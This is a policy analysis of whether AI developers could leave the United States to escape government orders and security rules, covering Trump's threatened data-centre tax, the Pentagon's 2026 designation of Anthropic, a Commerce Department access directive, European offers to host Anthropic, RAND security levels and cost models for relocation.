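Trump gave a more direct sign of his attitude after Google (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it planned to invest at least €13 billion in Finland over 2027 and 2028, mostly in data centres and related infrastructure. He objected within a week, writing that Google wanted to build there because it found American permits too hard to get and that he wanted the company to change its mind, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), a Russian technology report. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo,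 said he was not "very worried", Suopanki reported in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (2026).

Trump went further at a White House news conference on 20 November. He said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres in other countries, then added that they could do it but would face "a tremendous tax". He brought up Finland again and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials, as Mollman reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026).

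Trump gave no tax rate or starting date. *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (Information Age, 2026) points out that he also did not say whether the tax would cover data centres that American companies only lease. The answer would matter a great deal to AI developers, who rent much of their compute. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) mainly questions whether he has the authority to impose the tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval.

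Emergency powers are unlikely to let a president impose taxes without Congress. Woodruff argued that the court ruling against Trump's tariffs would not apply to blocking a company's exit, because tariffs are taxes and blocking an exit is an outright restriction. On that reasoning, taxation, which Trump threatened to use, is the tool a president controls least, and a president would have more trouble taxing a data centre in Finland by decree than stopping American chips from reaching it.

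The White House's summary of the news conference repeated the remarks, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). By early December there was still no order, bill or tax rate. The government did take formal action on compute in the week of the news conference, but on chip exports. *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries, as part of an effort to stop China from getting the technology through third countries.

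The episode supports Woodruff's claim about political will. Trump objected twice to a single investment by a company that showed no sign of leaving, so he would presumably object much more strongly to a real departure. The episode also shows that an objection can have much less force than a rule. Trump was still complaining about Finland two months after his first post, which suggests that the post had not settled the matter.

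Local opposition to data centres also makes it harder to keep compute in the United States. Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, in which voters favoured limiting data centre development in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures through November 2026. If American towns refuse data centres and Washington punishes companies for building abroad, some of the capacity might not get built anywhere. That would benefit a foreign rival even if no American developer moved.

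### Moving the seat, or moving slowly

A developer does not have to own data centres, so it could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American ones, without having to export any chips. Woodruff would reply that officials in Washington could still order Amazon or Microsoft to cut the company off. That reply works against a developer that wants complete independence, but less well against one that only wants to escape a particular rule, such as one that applies to companies with headquarters in the United States. Congress could prevent that escape by applying the rule to American data centres or to sales in the American market.

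Gradual moves are harder for the government to respond to. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its compute abroad and doubles its total every year, placing 60 per cent of each year's new capacity in other countries. After one year 35 per cent of its compute is abroad, after two years about 48 per cent, and after three years about 54 per cent. The company has closed nothing and sent no existing chips out of the country. Every new site has an ordinary commercial explanation, and at no point could a president have announced that the company was leaving. In the third year, it would have broken the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement to keep at least half its compute in the United States.

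Developers already have commercial reasons to build abroad. 凤凰网's *特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, lists a letter of intent that OpenAI signed for a 500-megawatt data centre in Argentina, along with compute projects in Norway and Malaysia. Anthropic has agreed to lease a site in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, to run its Claude models for local users from 2027. The report's reasons for American companies building abroad include cheaper power and land, faster service to nearby customers and local laws on where data must stay. Such projects would give a developer more places to go if it later wanted to leave the United States, although none of them is an attempt to escape American regulation.

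Woodruff expects even gradual moves to provoke a substantial backlash, and says a company would still struggle to disentangle itself from American banks and cloud providers. The tax threat bears out the prediction of a backlash. But the government has dropped the only rule that capped the share of compute abroad and has not replaced it, so a gradual move could be well advanced before anyone stopped it. Even so, it could not easily free the company from American chip technology, because every new site would need chips that the foreign direct product rule can cover. The likely result is a developer that has much of its compute abroad but still has to stay on reasonably good terms with the US government.

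### Whether courts or allies would resist

In 2020 two federal district courts blocked parts of Trump's first attempt to use the emergency powers act to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the act exempts informational materials. A developer could cite those rulings if the president tried to use the same act to keep its model weights in the country.

Export controls are harder to challenge. Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary procedures for suing a federal agency, so a company would usually have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It could point out how odd it is to stop a corporate relocation with a letter that depends on a link to weapons of mass destruction. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is also unsettled whether an AI provider "exports" anything when a foreign user sends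 a prompt and gets a reply. But sending the complete weights file to a server in another country looks much more like an ordinary export, so that doubt would not help a departing developer much.

Delay also favours the government. If a court took nine months to lift an order, the developer would be unable to move its money or buy chips during that time, while rivals trained new models. Investors and landlords abroad might not wait, and even if the company won its case, it could by then have no reason to leave.

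Allied governments have an interest in attracting the developers. After the tax threat, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that American companies had a strong incentive to build some of their infrastructure outside the United States, because keeping it all in one country made it vulnerable. "We would like to see that investment in Australia," he told ABC News, as reported by Information Age. He also said Australia would keep working with the American government, so he was not offering to shelter a company against that government's wishes.

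Woodruff expects Washington to block developers from moving even to close allies, because an ally might use frontier AI in ways that conflict with American interests. The essay's precedents include American pressure on foreign banks to disclose the holdings of Americans, threats to allies over chip exports to China, and sanctions that pushed European companies to stop dealing with Iran. The European Union resisted the Iran sanctions in 2018 by updating a law that forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large companies pulled out of Iran anyway, since they had more to lose in the United States.

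A departing AI developer's suppliers would face much the same choice. A friendly government could offer the developer land, power, visas and perhaps money, but it could not make a chipmaker or an international bank risk its American business. An ally could far more easily welcome individual researchers, or data centres that Washington had not yet forbidden. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said Australia had "a lease" rather than sovereignty if one event like the November news conference could cast doubt on its AI plans.

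## The view that unpredictable government power makes leaving attractive

The national security powers that might keep an AI developer in the United States could also give it a reason to leave. In 2026 the US government used national security law against Anthropic twice, and both times politicians or officials in Europe tried to attract the company. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, so it could hardly offer lighter rules. Austria's digital minister instead offered legal certainty, which makes sense if a company minds sudden government orders more than the predictable burden of regulation.

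Unpredictable government power might well lead a developer to leave, even for a country whose rules cost more on average. Suppose one government's rules cost a developer 2 per cent of its revenue every year. Under another government, there is a one in twenty chance each year of an order that stops all sales for three months. Such orders would cost the developer less on average, 1.25 per cent of revenue. But the developer can budget for the 2 per cent, while an order could arrive just as a large payment for data centres is due. Customers may also avoid a product that could suddenly be withdrawn, and the 1.25 per cent doesn't include those lost sales.

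Uncertainty can also keep a company where it is. Moving is expensive and hard to undo, so managers who don't know whether an order will last two weeks or two years have good reason to wait.

### The Pentagon's designation

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract and agreed not to use the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Six months later the Pentagon decided to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to all its AI contracts, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a University of Oxford commentary.

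On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

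The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March. It then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic knew that refusing would have consequences, but it had less reason to expect this penalty. Rosen notes that officials had previously used the law against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei, and never against an American company. The Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids instead.

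Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in late March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising them, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

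The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that under the law a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not a supply-chain risk.

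On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth, who holds that post, had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

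Nine months after the designation, American developers still could not be sure what the government may do to a company that refuses its contract terms.

### The directive of 12 June

The second dispute began with much less warning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

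Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found the method, according to a later Anthropic statement in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Applying the same standard to everyone, it said, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but officials had not published their evidence.

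Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Hegseth, meanwhile, posted that his department had kicked the company out of its building "forever" and that each passing day proved him right.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government cleared it for American organisations, and Anthropic said it would work with officials on access for foreign partners.

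Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

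In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, but OpenAI had no such quarrel. OpenAI had shown the government its models in advance and received a request, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Good relations with Washington may therefore make this kind of intervention milder without preventing it.

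### The legal grounds

Before the letter's contents became known, lawyers writing for Just Security guessed that it relied on powers over weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown later reported two other grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

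Mayer Brown called the department's use of these powers novel for several reasons, including that the department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights but not the models themselves, and foreign customers can use Claude without receiving its weights.

The department had also told companies, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export as long as the companies did not transfer any code or technology. Those three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

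The order was also far broader than the regulation on military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

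The novelty supports the view that such power is hard to plan for. A careful lawyer who read the three opinions in May would have told Anthropic that it could sell access to Fable 5 abroad without a licence. After June, the same lawyer would have to warn every AI developer that it might receive a similar letter. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality.

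The episode also complicates the claim that security rules drive companies away. Just Security suggested that, without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department might have no option except private, one-off directives like this one. Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If sudden orders are what make the United States unattractive, a strict law that replaced them could give developers a reason to stay. But a new licensing law would not reassure developers unless it also limited the Commerce Department's power to issue sudden orders outside it.

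### The German, British and Austrian offers

Matthias Mieves made the first offer in March. He is the digital policy spokesman for the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's government. He wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, calling the Pentagon dispute a "once-in-a-lifetime chance". He proposed that Europe offer Anthropic a base in a major city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, bring together European investors, including public ones, and guarantee the company a partnership with European governments. Mieves told DW that Anthropic's concern for protecting the individual "fits the legal situation in Europe". He admitted that the plan would probably fail, and said he wanted to make Europeans think bigger.

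The British approach was more modest. Staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology worked on proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* reported this in April, along with Amodei's plan to visit Britain in May, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic could have accepted both proposals and remained an American company, so neither would have protected it much from American officials.

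Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, made the third offer while the June directive was still in force. He urged the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic into the EU by offering "legal certainty, market access, capital" and values that fitted the company, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He did not say how the EU would do this. He also wrote that Anthropic would be "set free" in Europe rather than constrained, although the EU regulates AI through its AI Act.

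Of the three, Pröll came closest to arguing that legal certainty matters more than light regulation. But Europe's record on legal certainty is mixed. Legal uncertainty had already led Meta and Apple to hold back AI products there, and when Mieves wrote his letter, some companies were asking the EU to delay the AI Act. Pröll would have to argue that Brussels publishes its rules and debates them for years before they take effect. That process is slow and can be costly, but it gives companies advance notice of the rules.

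European politicians also did not agree that Europe should respond by attracting Anthropic. Most of those quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) wanted Europe to build its own AI. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of competitive AI. His criticism is closer to the view that costly rules hold developers back.

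### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and negotiated with the Commerce Department, but it did not publicly threaten to leave the United States. It did not comment to DW on Mieves's idea before publication and did not immediately respond to Reuters about Pröll's idea.

*US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI racing to expand in London and taking record amounts of office space. The article appeared on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's letter, so the letter cannot explain the expansion. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might have contributed, but OpenAI had no such dispute and had committed to a larger London office in February. Access to staff and customers is a simpler explanation for both companies' growth there.

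In August Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. In October it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The company did not say how many people would work there. These steps gave it more contacts and more places to put staff outside the United States, but they added to its existing operations, and no public evidence connects them with a plan to leave.

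Anthropic's legal seat and stock listing are easier to check. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before first selling shares to the public, lists a head office in San Francisco and incorporation in Delaware. The only exchange named on the cover is Nasdaq, in New York. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the shares began trading there on 19 November after a record sale of $81.3 billion. Anthropic could still add a second listing in London, but it went ahead with its main listing in the United States while its case against the Pentagon was unresolved.

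Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also said the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Prospectuses list many possible risks, so the warnings prove little about what managers expected, and investors who could read them still bought the shares.

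### Investors, cloud contracts and cash

Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, said he would be "extremely happy" if Anthropic came to Europe, but he called Mieves's plan unrealistic. He pointed out that Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors and that the company depended heavily on American cloud providers and capital markets. He feared a move might endanger its contracts and leave it short of cash. He also doubted that losing government work would ruin Anthropic, because demand for its products was growing rapidly.

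Judging by Anthropic's prospectus, published seven months later, cash looks like less of a problem than Abbou feared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. But he puts its commitments to pay for compute at roughly $800 billion, so its cash would cover about a sixth of them. The rest has to come from future sales or new investors, and a messy move could drive away both customers and investors.

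Investors may also have less power to stop a move than Abbou's remark implies. A company organised by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and the "strategic business partners" among the investors mainly hold shares that usually carry no vote. An independent trust can elect most of the board. If the founders and the board wanted to move the legal seat, Amazon and Google might find it hard to outvote them, though the two companies would have more influence as suppliers of compute.

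The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* gives two further reasons for doubt. It predicts that Trump would retaliate, and it describes Anthropic as deeply patriotic, noting that the company had objected to mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. It also says that American developers need European revenue to pay for their training runs, which gives Europe some leverage. That could help Europe negotiate the terms of its access to the models even if no developer relocates.

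Moving might not have protected Anthropic from the June order. The letter covered exports from the United States and also "reexports", meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. If Anthropic had moved its headquarters to Munich but kept training in America, the Commerce Department could have claimed the same power over its models. The company would probably have had to develop its next models abroad too, and other American laws could have blocked that. Moving would not have made the Pentagon's designation easier to escape either, because the law behind it is aimed at foreign threats and fits a foreign supplier better than an American one.

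### A short test of a long decision

The directive lasted 18 days, which is too short for any company to find a site, arrange the power supply and persuade several hundred researchers to emigrate. Anthropic also thought the order was a misunderstanding, so it had reason to expect a quick end. The fact that it stayed is therefore very weak evidence of what it would do if it lost foreign customers for a year.

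The Pentagon's designation has lasted much longer, but it has threatened a smaller part of Anthropic's business. The original $200 million contract was worth little more than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars if other customers cancelled, but by October it was profitable and about to sell shares. The more severe order against Anthropic ended quickly, and no developer has faced one that was both severe and lasting, which is when leaving would be most tempting.

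The June episode shows that the government could make a developer withdraw its best product within hours, without a new law or a public hearing. Future developers can take that into account when they choose where to incorporate or build. A count of companies that left would not include a founder who picks Toronto over San Francisco in 2028 because of the 2026 letter.

Foreign customers could react sooner, because changing suppliers is much easier than moving a laboratory. The Decoder reports an argument by AI investor Xiaoyin Qu that companies in Europe and even the United States could adopt Chinese models and run them on their own machines, where no American official could switch them off. That would be displacement, and it would help China, the main concern of American security policy. The Decoder itself objects that Europe would only exchange dependence on Washington for dependence on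 Beijing.

European governments were already trying to reduce their dependence before the shutdown. On 3 June, nine days before the letter, the European Commission proposed laws to support European chips, cloud computing and AI, with a target of about €422 billion in total investment over ten years. Supporters could cite the shutdown as a vivid example, but the Commission had not yet settled how to pay for the plan. Under the proposal, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and American companies could still compete for the rest.

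## What security rules cost, and whether moving escapes them

A developer cannot easily estimate the cost of an order like the June directive, because it doesn't know when the next one will come or how long it will last. With a published security rule, it can estimate how much the rule adds to its costs and how much of that it would avoid by leaving, then compare the savings with the cost of moving.

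### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of security costs uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop. The study drew on about thirty interviews with experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
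|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to the weights, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
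| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND warned that SL4 needs "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government that required SL5 would therefore impose a heavy burden for protection whose value the experts dispute.

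In 2024 RAND also judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly updates that judgement. It sets out a design for SL5 data centres that run finished models, and companies could build them today with proven technology. The design keeps the software fixed and limits outside connections. That may suit an army or an emergency service, but not researchers who keep rewriting their code to train the next model.

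### Money, research speed and hiring

Public estimates of the financial cost are scarce. One of the few large figures comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 facilities at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure seems to cover whole facilities, so the extra cost of SL5 over an ordinary data centre must be lower. The government would also own the buildings, so developers might not pay the full price.

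The cost depends on when a developer starts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Some SL5 features need years of preparation, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on work that developers would have to begin now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft.

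The draft also shows how SL5 would slow research. The research network would be disconnected from all outside networks. Within it, the models would sit in "weight enclaves", where no code could run until staff had tested and signed it. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. These restrictions would also slow a move abroad, since a developer could no longer send its weights to another country overnight.

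*Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by an employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how security rules would affect daily work. Researchers would wait for approval before running some experiments, discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. They might also lose the help of the newest models, which would hurt more as those models came to match human researchers. The essay doesn't estimate the delay in months.

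Even a modest slowdown could be expensive. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If we assume that slower research would cost a company of that size 5 per cent of its revenue, the company would lose about $1.6 billion a year.

Hiring would become harder too. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. In the top two, the company would interview candidates and their references. Staff with the most sensitive access would also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after they left. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Nevo thinks deeper screening may require exceptions to American employment law.

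Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Research ideas are even harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A developer can restrict access to a file without much affecting most of its staff, but to protect ideas it has to restrict what people say and to whom. Restrictions on speech would probably put off more recruits, though good figures are lacking.

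### What a developer would spend anyway

A security rule can give a developer a reason to leave only through the cost it adds to what the developer would have spent on security anyway. Developers protect their weights without being told to, because a thief who copied them would get a very expensive product for nothing. If a rule required security worth 3 per cent of a developer's spending, and the developer would have spent 1 per cent without the rule, the rule would add 2 per cent.

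At the lower levels, the burden may be close to zero. Many of RAND's experts believed that organisations of all kinds already used many of the measures. When announcing a new version of its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards on its own and at "reasonable costs". It gave no figure, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, because Anthropic's scale covers misuse as well as theft.

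Developers would voluntarily do much less at the higher security levels. Nevo and IAPS argue that a company bears only part of the harm when a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, so it invests too little in preventing that. Nevo adds that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone pays for strong security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the same policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic now presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, partly because it might fall behind if it acted alone.

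This suggests that a rule could put a developer at less of a disadvantage than doing the same thing voluntarily. If the law required Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to meet SL4, Anthropic would no longer lose ground to the other two by complying. It could still lose ground to a foreign rival that the law didn't cover.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. A developer that left the United States to avoid an SL5 rule would give up the US government's help and would need another government's help to reach SL5.

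### When moving pays

A company that cares only about profit would move if:

**present value of the burden escaped > cost of moving + lost access + expected penalties**

Present value converts future costs into today's money. A burden of *B* a year for *n* years, at a discount rate *r*, has a present value of *B* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] ÷ *r*. Over ten years at 10 per cent, this is about 6.14 times the yearly burden. Lost access is the profit and support the company gives up by leaving, such as profit from customers it can no longer serve. Expected penalties are the possible fines multiplied by the chance of having to pay them.

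Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year and owns a $40 billion cluster, which is a group of connected AI chips with the buildings and power equipment they need. This developer would be bigger than Anthropic was in early 2026. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $8.9 billion for the first half of that year, an annual rate of about $18 billion.

At 2 per cent of this developer's spending, a security rule would cost $0.8 billion a year, which has a present value of about $4.9 billion over ten years. Replacing the cluster abroad would cost $40 billion, so the developer would stay. Even if the developer lost no access and faced no penalties, the rule would have to cost about $6.5 billion a year, or 16 per cent of its spending, before moving saved money.

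Some estimates of compliance costs are that high. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites a forecast that the EU's AI Act will add up to 17 per cent to the development costs of affected projects. At 17 per cent, the imaginary developer would pay an extra $6.8 billion a year, just enough to justify leaving. But the paper also cites an estimate that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, which is negligible for a company of this size. Much of the work is legal advice and documentation, so its cost probably doesn't grow in proportion to a developer's spending on chips.

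A ban on foreign sales could make moving worthwhile. If it removed $7.5 billion of yearly profit, the loss over ten years would have a present value of about $46 billion, compared with the $40 billion cost of a new cluster. But lost access and penalties could easily use up the $6 billion difference. The developer would also have to rebuild its models beyond the reach of American export controls, or the ban might still apply.

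The result depends heavily on how long the ban lasts; the June directive lasted 18 days. If there were a one in five chance each year that the government would lift the ban, the present value of its cost would fall to about $24 billion, and the developer would do better to stay.

### A data centre not yet built

A new data centre is different because the developer has to spend the $40 billion wherever it builds, so building abroad adds only the difference in cost between the two sites. Suppose the foreign site would cost 5 per cent more, or $2 billion. If the 2 per cent rule applies only to training inside the United States, and the new site would do all the training that the rule covers, building abroad saves $4.9 billion. A rule that costs far too little to make a developer move an existing cluster could therefore still lead it to build the next one abroad.

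How soon a data centre opens can matter as much as the security rule. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. If $40 billion buys roughly a gigawatt, ten times the capacity in that example, a year's delay would cost about $5 billion. A foreign site that opened a year later than the American one would lose the whole saving from escaping the rule, and one that opened a year earlier would double it.

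Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists permits, environmental reviews, shortages of components and skilled labour, and local opposition among the causes of delay at American sites. A developer could build abroad mainly to avoid these delays and still blame a security rule. A government that wanted to impose the rule and keep the data centre could offset most of the burden by getting the site connected to the grid a year sooner.

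Developers also have to decide where to replace existing clusters as their chips go out of date. A developer that would never abandon a working cluster might build its replacement abroad. It would still have to get the chips there, which the US government can prevent.

### Rules that apply after a move

Moving abroad frees a developer from a rule only if the rule depends on where the developer works. If a law covers training runs inside the United States, a developer can avoid it by training in Canada. If the law covers every frontier model sold in the United States, a developer in Toronto has the same duty as one in San Francisco, unless it gives up its American customers.

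Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a developer depends mainly on the market it serves. Yew and colleagues explain that the Act covers foreign providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, and that it can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to regulate the models that people in a country can use would work in much the same way. A French developer could not avoid such a rule by moving to California and selling its model in France.

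The threat behind a market rule has to be credible. Yew and colleagues put the AI Act's heaviest fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, but fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models are capped at 3 per cent. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, 3 per cent would be about $1 billion. If managers saw a one in ten chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be $100 million, well below the $0.8 billion yearly burden in the example. A fine alone might not make compliance worthwhile, but a company would lose much more if the regulator took its product off the market.

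A law can also apply to a company's property abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that American companies notify their government of large computing jobs in data centres they own abroad. A developer could then not hide a training run by renting an American cloud provider's data centre in Finland, though it could still use one owned by a Finnish company.

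### Gaps in market rules

Yew and colleagues looked for ways companies could obey the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. In one, staff outside the EU read a model's output and make a decision that affects someone inside it. For example, a model might assess a German job applicant and an employee in Singapore send the employer a recommendation. The company could argue that only a human judgement had reached the EU, although the Act's preamble says the law should cover output intended for use there. This might work for hiring or lending, but it hardly suits a frontier developer whose model answers millions of customers directly.

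Moving servers abroad may not put a company beyond the reach of a law. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant work took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them in the state. Training abroad may help more with copyright, since it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. Yew and colleagues had few cases of companies exploiting the AI Act, which was still new, so many of their examples are predictions based on other laws.

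A developer may be able to avoid the rules without moving anything. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the main legal thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not to run it. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation on each answer. That would put the model below both the Californian and European thresholds.

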